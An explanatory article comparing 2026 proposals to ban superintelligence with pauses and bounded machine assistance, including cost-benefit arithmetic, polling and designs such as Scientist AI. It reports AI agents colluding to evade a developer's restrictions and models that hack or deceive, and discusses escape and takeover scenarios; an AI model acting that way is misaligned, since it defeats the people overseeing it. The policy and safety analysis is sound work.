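# Bans on advanced AI and human suffering: prohibition compared with bounded machine assistance

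## What the proposed bans would forbid

A ban on advanced AI is a law that makes it a crime to build or use some class of machines that do work otherwise requiring human reasoning. Supporters argue that advanced AI could cause enormous suffering, or even end humanity. Opponents answer that a ban would also cause suffering because people would stay in dangerous jobs, cures would arrive later, and some people might be forced to do work that machines could do. Others would allow machine help within fixed limits. The strength of each argument depends on what the law would forbid, and the proposals of late 2026 forbid quite different things.

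On 8 September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, roughly AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Neither bill is likely to pass soon. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the American bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. That same week, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the new Congress, aimed only at AI that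 designs and builds better AI.

The dispute is mainly about general models, which handle many kinds of task and which most people know through chatbots. The leading ones now write software, break into computer systems and do some of the research that produces their successors. They also work as agents, planning and carrying out a series of actions towards a goal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. OpenAI released a model named Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders first announced his bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted the coincidence and reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said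 Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning.

Developers' control over AI has lagged behind its abilities. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites an episode in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

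### Where the idea of a ban comes from

The idea of outlawing machine intelligence is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country whose people destroyed their machines centuries earlier, after a scholar persuaded them that machines were evolving faster than any animal and would eventually supplant humanity. They argued for years over whether to include a mangle that washerwomen used, and finally abolished every invention of the previous 271 years, which was just far enough back to cover the mangle. People drafting bans today also have trouble with borderline cases.

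Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) and its sequels take place long after the Butlerian Jihad, a holy war against thinking machines that many readers believe is named after Samuel Butler. The war produced a commandment, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind", and specially trained people now do the work of computers. *Dune notes*, an annotated collection of passages from the novels, makes a good case that Herbert's rebels were fighting dependence on machines, not killer robots. People had handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to be freed, and were then enslaved by other people who owned machines.

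The prequels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, beginning with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), turned the Jihad into a war of survival against a computer tyrant. On Poritrin, a world on the human side that rejects thinking machines, the nobles depend on slaves captured from other planets. This is a vivid picture of a ban leading to forced labour, but it is fictional, and the machines in the same book also keep human slaves.

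### Four policies

Fictional and real proposals fit on a scale of four policies, from the strictest to the most permissive.

| Policy | What it forbids | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Any machine that does work needing human reasoning | Engines and tools that do no reasoning |
| Superintelligence ban | AI above some level of general ability, or with the power to overcome human control | Narrow systems (AI for one kind of task, such as reading X-rays) and weaker general models |
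| Pause | New systems above some threshold, until a set date or until set conditions hold | Existing systems and smaller new ones |
| Bounded assistance | Systems that go past fixed limits on what they can do, how widely, or how far unsupervised | Machine help inside those limits |

Only Erewhon and the *Dune* universe have anything like a total ban. The Sanders-Casar bill combines several of these policies.

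### Bans on superintelligence

The best-known call for a superintelligence ban is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, as well as the political strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated March 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

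Several signatories said they want other kinds of AI. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants to "rapidly develop" tools that help cure diseases. The computer scientist Stuart Russell denies that the proposal is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition better than the public one, because the prohibition would stand if scientists agreed that a system was safe but the public still did not want it. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition was met, and it proposes no penalties, so others would have to settle these details when drafting a law.

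The US ban drafted by Sanders and Casar has no conditions for lifting it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the day of the announcement, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

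The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" characteristics and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. The first, as quoted in Reason, is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. The others, according to Roll Call, are the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill covers precursors because a ban that took effect only once a superintelligence existed would come too late if it could overpower the people trying to switch it off.

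The British bill relies on the same reasoning but defines superintelligence differently. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from AI, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The definition does not depend on outperforming people at mental tasks, so a model that diagnosed illness better than every doctor in the country would not meet it. In PoliticsHome, Sobel also presents superintelligence as a national security threat.

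Most of the draft's practical effect would come from its rules on precursors. It lists four skills that a system might perform with little or no meaningful human direction: carrying out cyberattacks, harmfully manipulating people, acquiring money and resources, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Work designed to materially improve any of these skills would count as the crime of facilitating superintelligence. So would automated AI research in which a system sets the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each main stage. Individuals could receive up to life imprisonment, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A developer who deliberately worked towards superintelligence could not use an intention "to produce benefits of any kind" as a defence.

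Other clauses would limit the restrictions. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions for developers, keep the burden in proportion to the risk, and explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than the threat requires. Under the ControlAI draft, selling or using an existing model would mostly remain lawful, but making the next version better at hacking would be illegal.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined, but ministers were open to narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, but private members' bills of this kind very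 rarely become law.

### Pauses and limits

In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, cites that letter and announces a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

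The Sanders-Casar bill contains a pause separate from its permanent ban. Stan (2026), citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that the pause applies to systems that took 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more arithmetic operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that threshold, so the pause would stop every leading laboratory from training a successor to its best model. A typical narrow system for reading X-rays needs far less computing and would fall below the threshold.

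The pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Because it has no end date, the pause could become indefinite if a president or Congress never finished staffing the department. Afterwards, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Casar defends these requirements by saying that no other industry may set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. The sponsors add that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

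Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, would accept a pause lasting several years and has called for an AI agency since 2023. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that amounts to bounded assistance. Developers could keep building narrow tools, as well as systems that are well below the current best in software development, cyber skills and autonomy. They could build something more intelligent, general and autonomous only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control it. Marcus prefers this approach because it gives companies an incentive to meet the standard, whereas a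 permanent ban would leave them waiting for an act of Congress.

### Whether the American bill would cover models already on sale

The sponsors' summary uses the phrase "match or exceed", so the ban it describes would cover systems that only equal people, usually called AGI, as well as superintelligence. If Brockman is right about Astra, OpenAI released a model on 3 September that met the definition Sanders and Casar published the same day.

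What a ban would forbid also depends heavily on which humans the drafters have in mind. The leading chatbots can translate, draft a contract, explain organic chemistry and write working code, and very few people can do all four. These models therefore already match an ordinary adult across a broad range of tasks, but they would match the best specialists only in some fields. The Statement on Superintelligence settles the point by specifying *all* humans, whereas the summary does not specify which humans it means.

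The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September appears to be narrower. Stan describes its first definition as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the Associated Press also uses the word "exceeds". Under that wording, the ban would not cover a model that only equalled people, and prosecutors would have to show that a system outperforms people in most domains. They would need an agreed list of domains and a fair test for each, which nobody has. Marcus thinks the proposal is naive about this difficulty.

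But the change of wording may make little practical difference, because the precursor clause covers current models anyway. In their press release introducing the bill, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden characteristics. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, concludes from the sponsors' description that the bill would make today's leading models illegal, and adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

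A defender of the bill could reply that to "automate" research means to automate the whole process, which METR's estimate does not establish, and that a court would interpret the statute, not its publicity. This reply is somewhat persuasive on research but weaker on hacking, because the sponsors justify the bill partly by citing models that have already broken into other companies' systems. Under the wording that Reason quotes, the strongest general models of late 2026 would probably be illegal to possess or deploy, regardless of what happens to the word "match".

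Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. He is right about narrow systems and small models. But a hospital or laboratory that relied on one of the strongest general models would have to give it up, or wait for a version from which the developer had removed the forbidden abilities under the agency's supervision. The bill's effect on medicine depends heavily on how much useful ability would remain after that removal, which is a technical question.

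### Total bans and actual bills

None of these proposals would forbid a combine harvester, a remote-controlled mining machine or a program that reads X-rays, unless the program also had one of the forbidden abilities. Many arguments that a ban causes suffering nevertheless assume a total ban and a world something like Poritrin, where people must do the physical and mental work forbidden to machines. The inference from a total ban to suffering is fairly direct, because somebody still has to do the work without the machine. For a superintelligence ban or a pause, the inference also requires that the machine that would have spared the worker dep ​end on an AI system above the legal threshold.

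The argument about delayed cures applies more strongly to the actual bills, because they would stop or freeze the general models that people hope will speed up medical research. Even so, the loss from such a law is only what the forbidden systems would have achieved beyond what the permitted ones can still do.

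## What it means for a ban to reduce suffering

People on both sides of the argument tend to call pain, early death, missed happiness and lower pay all suffering, but one can occur without another. If a rock fall kills a miner instantly, he feels nothing, but he loses perhaps forty years of life and his family may grieve for decades. If he survives with crushed legs, he may live almost as long as he would have but suffer for the rest of his life. If a machine takes over his job and he finds work he likes at lower pay, he has lost income without suffering, though he will suffer if he can no longer feed his children. If the pay cut only means that he misses a holiday, and he spends the week contentedly at home, he has lost some happiness but has not suffered.

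Suffering in the narrow sense is experience so unpleasant that the person having it wants it to stop. It includes grief, terror and humiliation as well as pain, but not the aching legs that a runner enjoys. Some philosophers use a wider definition, under which people suffer whenever their lives go badly by an objective standard such as health or freedom, even if they do not mind. A boy who has hauled ore since he was six and cannot imagine another life may feel less distress than a man whom soldiers forced into the same mine last week, but under the wider definition the boy suffers however he feels. The narrow sense is more useful for judging a ban, because the boy's lost freedom can then count as a separate harm without anyone having to prove that he is miserable.

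### DALYs, QALYs and life satisfaction

Health researchers often count harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A person's total is the years lost to early death, plus the years lived with an illness multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). A miner who dies at 40 but could have expected to reach 85 loses 45 DALYs. Another who lives for 20 years with a lung disease that has a weight of 0.2 loses 4. The weights come largely from surveys in which people read descriptions of two patients and pick the healthier one. The weights therefore measure lost health, which is only a rough guide to how the patient feels.

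Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) count years gained, with a year in full health worth 1 and a year of being dead worth 0. To value the states in between, researchers typically describe a patient's mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, then ask members of the public how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in that condition. Some QALY scales go below zero for conditions that people judge worse than death. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) scale doesn't, so a year of torture can't count as worse than a year of being dead. This is a serious defect when assessing a catastrophe that would leave people alive and in agony.

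DALYs and QALYs also miss much of the harm of forced labour. A healthy person who works under threat adds nothing to the DALY count until they fall ill or get hurt, and they lose QALYs only if they report pain, anxiety or trouble with daily life. A ban that drove ten thousand healthy people into forced labour could therefore barely change either measure.

Surveys of life satisfaction ask people to rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10, and economists can add up the points across people and years. The ratings fall after bereavement or unemployment, which health measures mostly overlook. But people adjust their expectations to what they have, so the boy in the mine might well answer 6, and surveys may not reach him at all. Because the dead give no rating, anyone comparing an early death with a miserable year must decide which score is no better than being dead, and economists have not agreed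 on one. None of these measures covers animals or, if machines can suffer, machines. It is probably most sensible to count injuries and delayed cures in DALYs and to report forced labour separately, without converting it to DALYs.

### Painless extinction

If an AI system released a gas that killed everyone on Earth in their sleep on the same night, nobody would feel pain or fear, and nobody would be left to grieve. Measured only by human suffering, this would be an improvement, because it would prevent all later human suffering. But almost everyone thinks it would be one of the worst things that could happen.

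People who want a ban because AI might end humanity must therefore count the deaths, the lost happiness or the end of human history as bad in themselves, apart from any suffering. Their opponents also care about more than suffering. Someone who complains that a ban would delay cures is thinking of the years of life patients would lose as well as their pain, since even a heart attack that kills in seconds is worth preventing. In this dispute, "reducing suffering" loosely means reducing harm in a wider sense, which includes early death and loss of freedom.

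A catastrophe would probably involve a great deal of pain, so even someone who cared only about suffering would have reason to fear one. But that person would have to weigh the pain of humanity's last weeks against all the later suffering that extinction would prevent. Most supporters of a ban would refuse to count preventing suffering in this way as a benefit.

### Adding up a ban's effects

A ban reduces harm overall if it prevents more harm than it causes. As a sum:

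net effect = H + (p₀ − p₁) × C − R − E

H is the everyday harm the forbidden systems would have done, such as through fraud. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ without the ban and p₁ with it, and C is the harm a catastrophe would do. R is the relief forgone, which is the deaths, illnesses and injuries the forbidden systems would have prevented. E is the harm from enforcement, including prison terms and money that could have paid for something else.

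Each term is a difference from what would have happened without the ban. If the leading companies would have paused anyway, their pause doesn't count as an effect of the ban. If a permitted remote-controlled digger would protect the miner just as well, his safety is not part of R. The length of the ban matters too. A ten-year pause delays a cure by ten years, while a permanent ban may prevent it altogether. But a pause only postpones the risk of catastrophe unless people use the time to make AI safer.

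This example uses invented round numbers, measured in billions of years of healthy life. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 billion people, who would lose 30 healthy years each, so C is 300. A worldwide ban lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which saves an expected 1% of 300, or 3. The ban also prevents 0.3 of everyday harm, but it loses 2 by delaying cures and safer machines, and enforcement takes away another 0.2. The net gain is 1.1.

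| Assumption | H | (p₀ − p₁) × C | R | E | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls from 2% to 1% | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | +1.1 |
| Risk falls only to 1.5% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Risk falls to 1.5%, and permitted systems supply half the lost relief | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Risk falls to 1.5%, and lost future generations make C ten times larger | 0.3 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | +13.1 |
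| Work moves to less careful developers, and risk rises to 2.1% | 0.3 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −2.2 |

Changing the estimate of how much a ban lowers the risk by half a percentage point turns a beneficial ban into a harmful one. With the other original figures, the ban breaks even when it lowers the risk by (R + E − H) ÷ C = 1.9 ÷ 300, or about 0.63 of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. People who feel sure that a ban would do good usually believe it would lower the risk by far more than this, while those who feel sure it would do harm usually believe it would hardly lower the risk at all. Some disagree about C instead, partly for moral reasons.

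### The miner and the bystander

In the sum, a year of healthy life has the same value whoever gains or loses it and however the loss comes about. Many people think it matters who is affected and how. A second invented case makes their reasons easier to compare.

Suppose a thousand miners each have a 1 in 100 chance of dying underground during their careers (the real odds vary enormously from mine to mine). Machines run by an advanced AI system could do their work and remove that risk. The same technology carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would kill all of the million people in a distant region, who would get nothing from the mine. On average, ten miners would die under a ban and ten bystanders would die without one, though the technology would almost certainly kill nobody and might kill a million people. If everyone involved has the same number of years left to live, the expected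 years of life lost are equal under both policies, and only further moral assumptions can favour one.

**Future people.** A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this view when he calculates how much risk the benefits of superintelligence could justify. On this view, the miners and the bystanders count equally, and the case stays balanced. An impersonal view also counts people who might never exist. It favours the ban, because the disaster would prevent the bystanders' descendants from existing, whereas ten scattered deaths would barely change the size of the region's population.

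The person-affecting view can also weaken the case against a ban. A law that changes how people live and work will change who meets whom, and so which children are born. A cure that arrives in eighty years would mostly help people whose existence depends on today's choices. On a strict person-affecting view, their loss counts for little if a ban delays the cure, as does the loss of the generations that extinction would prevent. The view therefore favours quick benefits to people already alive, such as a miner who could leave the tunnel next year.

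*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the common claim that simple utilitarian reasoning supports slowing AI down for safety. Utilitarians count welfare wherever it occurs, so if AI systems replaced humanity and led good lives, a consistent utilitarian might conclude that much of the future's value had survived. According to the essay, a utilitarian could still favour delay by arguing that the AIs would have no morally valuable consciousness, or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. Without such a premise, the case for delay seems to depend on a special concern for human beings. Most people have that concern, and there is nothing disreputable about it, but anyone relying on it should state it as an assumption.

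Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Each miner is a thousand times more likely to die than each bystander, so before anyone knows who will die, the miners have a much stronger claim, which favours using the machines. Their claim looks weaker after the event, because a disaster would kill a million bystanders, each as badly off as a dead miner. If the bystanders are subsistence farmers and the miners earn good wages, priority to the worst off may also favour the farmers, even though each of them runs a smaller risk.

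**Doing and allowing.** Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. This gives the company that builds the machines a reason to hold back, because it would be killing the bystanders but only failing to help the miners. It also gives lawmakers a reason to hesitate before imposing a ban. A legislature that passes no law fails to stop a harm that someone else does, but one that passes a ban keeps help from reaching the miners, which is more like holding back a lifeguard than declining to swim. A defender of the ban can answer that the lifeguard may not run over a sunbather on the way to the water. That seems right when the sunbather's death is likely, but it is less clear when the odds are 1 in 100,000.

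**Consent.** The miners took the job, perhaps because the valley offered no other, and their wages compensate them at least a little for the danger. The bystanders did not agree to the risk and gain nothing from it. A rule against exposing anyone to any risk without their agreement would prohibit the technology, but it would also prohibit cars and power stations. A more workable rule allows small risks if the people exposed to them share the benefits or had a fair say in the decision, and neither is true of the bystanders. This is the best argument for the ban in the example, and it does not depend on counting future generations. But the miners can make a similar objection to the ban, because it would keep them in danger and they may not have agreed to that either, especially if their labour is forced.

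### Polls as evidence of consent

Campaigners cite polls because nobody can ask eight billion people for individual permission. The Future of Life Institute published a figure of 64% alongside the Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin presents it as the share of Americans who think superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The 64% figure comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that critics warned of extreme risks while proponents expected enormous benefits. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that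 30% answered that nobody should ever develop such AI, and a further 34% would allow it only once its safety and controllability had been confirmed. Together, these groups make up the 64%. This is fair evidence that most Americans did not accept the risk as it stood, but only the first group wanted a permanent ban.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to be everyone except the 5% who wanted development as fast as possible, so it would include the undecided and the about 11% who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

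The same respondents took the benefits seriously. About 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, and 65% said the same of eliminating dangerous jobs. Expert-level AI was defined in the survey as equal to skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. On superhuman AI, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it, while 23% called it a bad reason. Some of that 23% presumably thought extinction too unlikely to matter, and others may have been confused by a question that asked them to rate reasons *not* to do something, so the figure is not good evidence that nearly a quarter of Americans are indifferent to extinction.

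Support for stopping AI development depends on the alternatives offered. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of the same sample also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, a separate result with the same value. But respondents could support several approaches at once, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents had to choose in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September 2026. In that poll, 30% picked stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow it down. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had reported the same preference for slowing over stopping.

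The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found a similar pattern among 1,007 likely voters in June. In its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters who had to choose among policies preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. When asked to agree or disagree, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. The choice among policies is better evidence because agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement. That choice also suggests that a conditional rule, close to bounded assistance, has wider support than a permanent prohibition.

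In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll whose main result was also 64%, but on a different question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The poll interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone on 24–28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. These answers don't measure support for a ban, since a person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose one. About 8 in 10 said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about half said so of promoting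 innovation.

Opinion on the pace of AI had hardly changed since February, when 63% gave the same answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The surveys are not strictly comparable, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did.

There is less direct evidence on the Sanders-Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, almost two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, so voters responded to a description of a proposal whose wording apparently changed afterwards. The 68% figure does not show support for criminal penalties on models already in use.

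The polls are fairly strong evidence that most Americans have not agreed to let companies build superhuman AI at whatever risk the companies think fit. They are much weaker evidence of consent to the losses a ban would cause. Quinnipiac came closest to mentioning a drawback when it asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. But slower development is abstract, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a cancer drug arriving ten years late. All these surveys also covered a single country, while a catastrophe could kill people everywhere. A majority can settle what the law should be, but it cannot consent on behalf of the miner or the bystander who disagrees.

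### Suffering-focused ethics

Several of the people who worry most about suffering are unsure about a ban, though they might seem its natural supporters. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special importance to preventing suffering. Most of these views also give weight to other things, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) points out, so someone who holds one can still think painless extinction would be terrible. Only the strictest version, on which nothing except suffering matters, implies that it would be an improvement. Even on that version, there are strong reasons never to try to cause extinction, including respect for the great majority of people who value other things.

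These writers most fear an s-risk, a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that such risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* judges the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. Such an outcome could be far worse than everyone's death, so C in the sum would have to be larger than any count of lost years.

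That does not settle the matter in favour of a ban, because the worst outcomes do not all come from AI that escapes human control. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* describes a state or company using AI to entrench its rule, the spread of systems like factory farming, and the creation of artificial minds that can suffer. All of these could happen with people in charge. The *Beginner's guide* concludes that making AI follow human intentions seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, considers it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, and he thinks this holds for nearly all impartial values as well as suffering-focused ones. In his view, people debating a pause too often treat the future as "doom vs. non-doom" and overlook how much severe suffering a future under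 human control could contain.

*The case for suffering-focused AI governance* acknowledges that advanced AI might also relieve suffering on a large scale, through medicine and scientific research. A ban that prevented both this relief and new forms of cruelty could increase or reduce suffering overall.

The Center for Reducing Suffering also reports a more basic doubt, that AI may spread as gradually as electricity did and never become powerful enough to deserve such attention. Progress in 2026 has weakened that doubt considerably. It has done much less to resolve the uncertainty about policy, because it is still unclear whether people would use powerful AI to end factory farming or to expand it. The center suggests favouring work that would be useful in many possible futures, such as research on artificial suffering and on how AI systems can cooperate, while staying ready to act more directly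 if needed.

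## Bounded machine assistance and where its limits would lie

Supporters of bounded assistance want to keep the help machines give while stopping any system from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about what to limit. Some would leave every action to people. Others would limit the size of the task or the mix of abilities in one system, or would not allow systems to have goals.

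### Four designs

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. As Karnofsky defines them, tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some aim. A tool then shows its user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out.

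*Tools versus agents*, a discussion of the proposal, describes a case in which someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans: kill every human, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the killing, since nobody suffers after a painless extinction. A tool would only list it, and a person could reject it. But this protection works only if the person can see what is wrong with a plan. The tool's summary of a plan might leave out the drawback people would care about most, an objection that Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. People also check a system less as they come to trust it, as drivers do when they follow a satnav down the wrong road.

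Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the assumption that very capable AI must resemble a single mind pursuing a goal. He described a large collection of separate services that could together automate human work bit by bit. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as delivering a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Services may take actions, so a program that books a hotel room within a set budget qualifies. Drexler also counted AI research and development among the possible services. The Sanders-Casar and ControlAI bills would both restrict the automation of that research and development.

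*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre would forbid that combination but allow systems with one or two of the properties. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, his least worrying examples are a bot that bids at auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go superbly but does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties would need much more careful management. Aguirre acknowledges that some permitted systems would be unsafe, and he compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can do plenty of damage but is easier to control than a pet tiger.

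In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a highly intelligent system with no goals, whose only action would be to state how probable something is. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. One part of Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would weigh the theories' predictions to answer questions. If two equally good theories gave different answers on whether a drug damages the liver, the system would report an intermediate probability instead of relying on one theory. Researchers could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high.

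Bengio's group has since turned the idea into a formal argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose two changes to ordinary training. The training data would record "someone claimed X" separately from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. And developers would never reward the system for what happens after people act on its answers, which removes the most obvious way for it to learn manipulation. Under stated assumptions, the researchers prove that

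chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ f × k

Here f is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others, and k is the factor by which training could accidentally raise that share. If f were one in a billion and k were a thousand (both invented numbers), the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers expect f to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, such as rating every step of the same plot as harmless.

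The inequality is proved, but the case for small values of f and k rests on argument rather than measurement. The researchers specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they don't supply a finished algorithm for it. Their result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges most of these gaps and says that LawZero is researching agentic extensions. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the nonprofit plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail. Scientist AI is a research programme, and nobody can yet use it in place of the general models that a ban would remove.

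### Sorting four machines

These designs agree on easy cases and disagree on some that matter a great deal. The table applies each rule to four machines.

| Machine | Tool AI | AI services | Aguirre's rule | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
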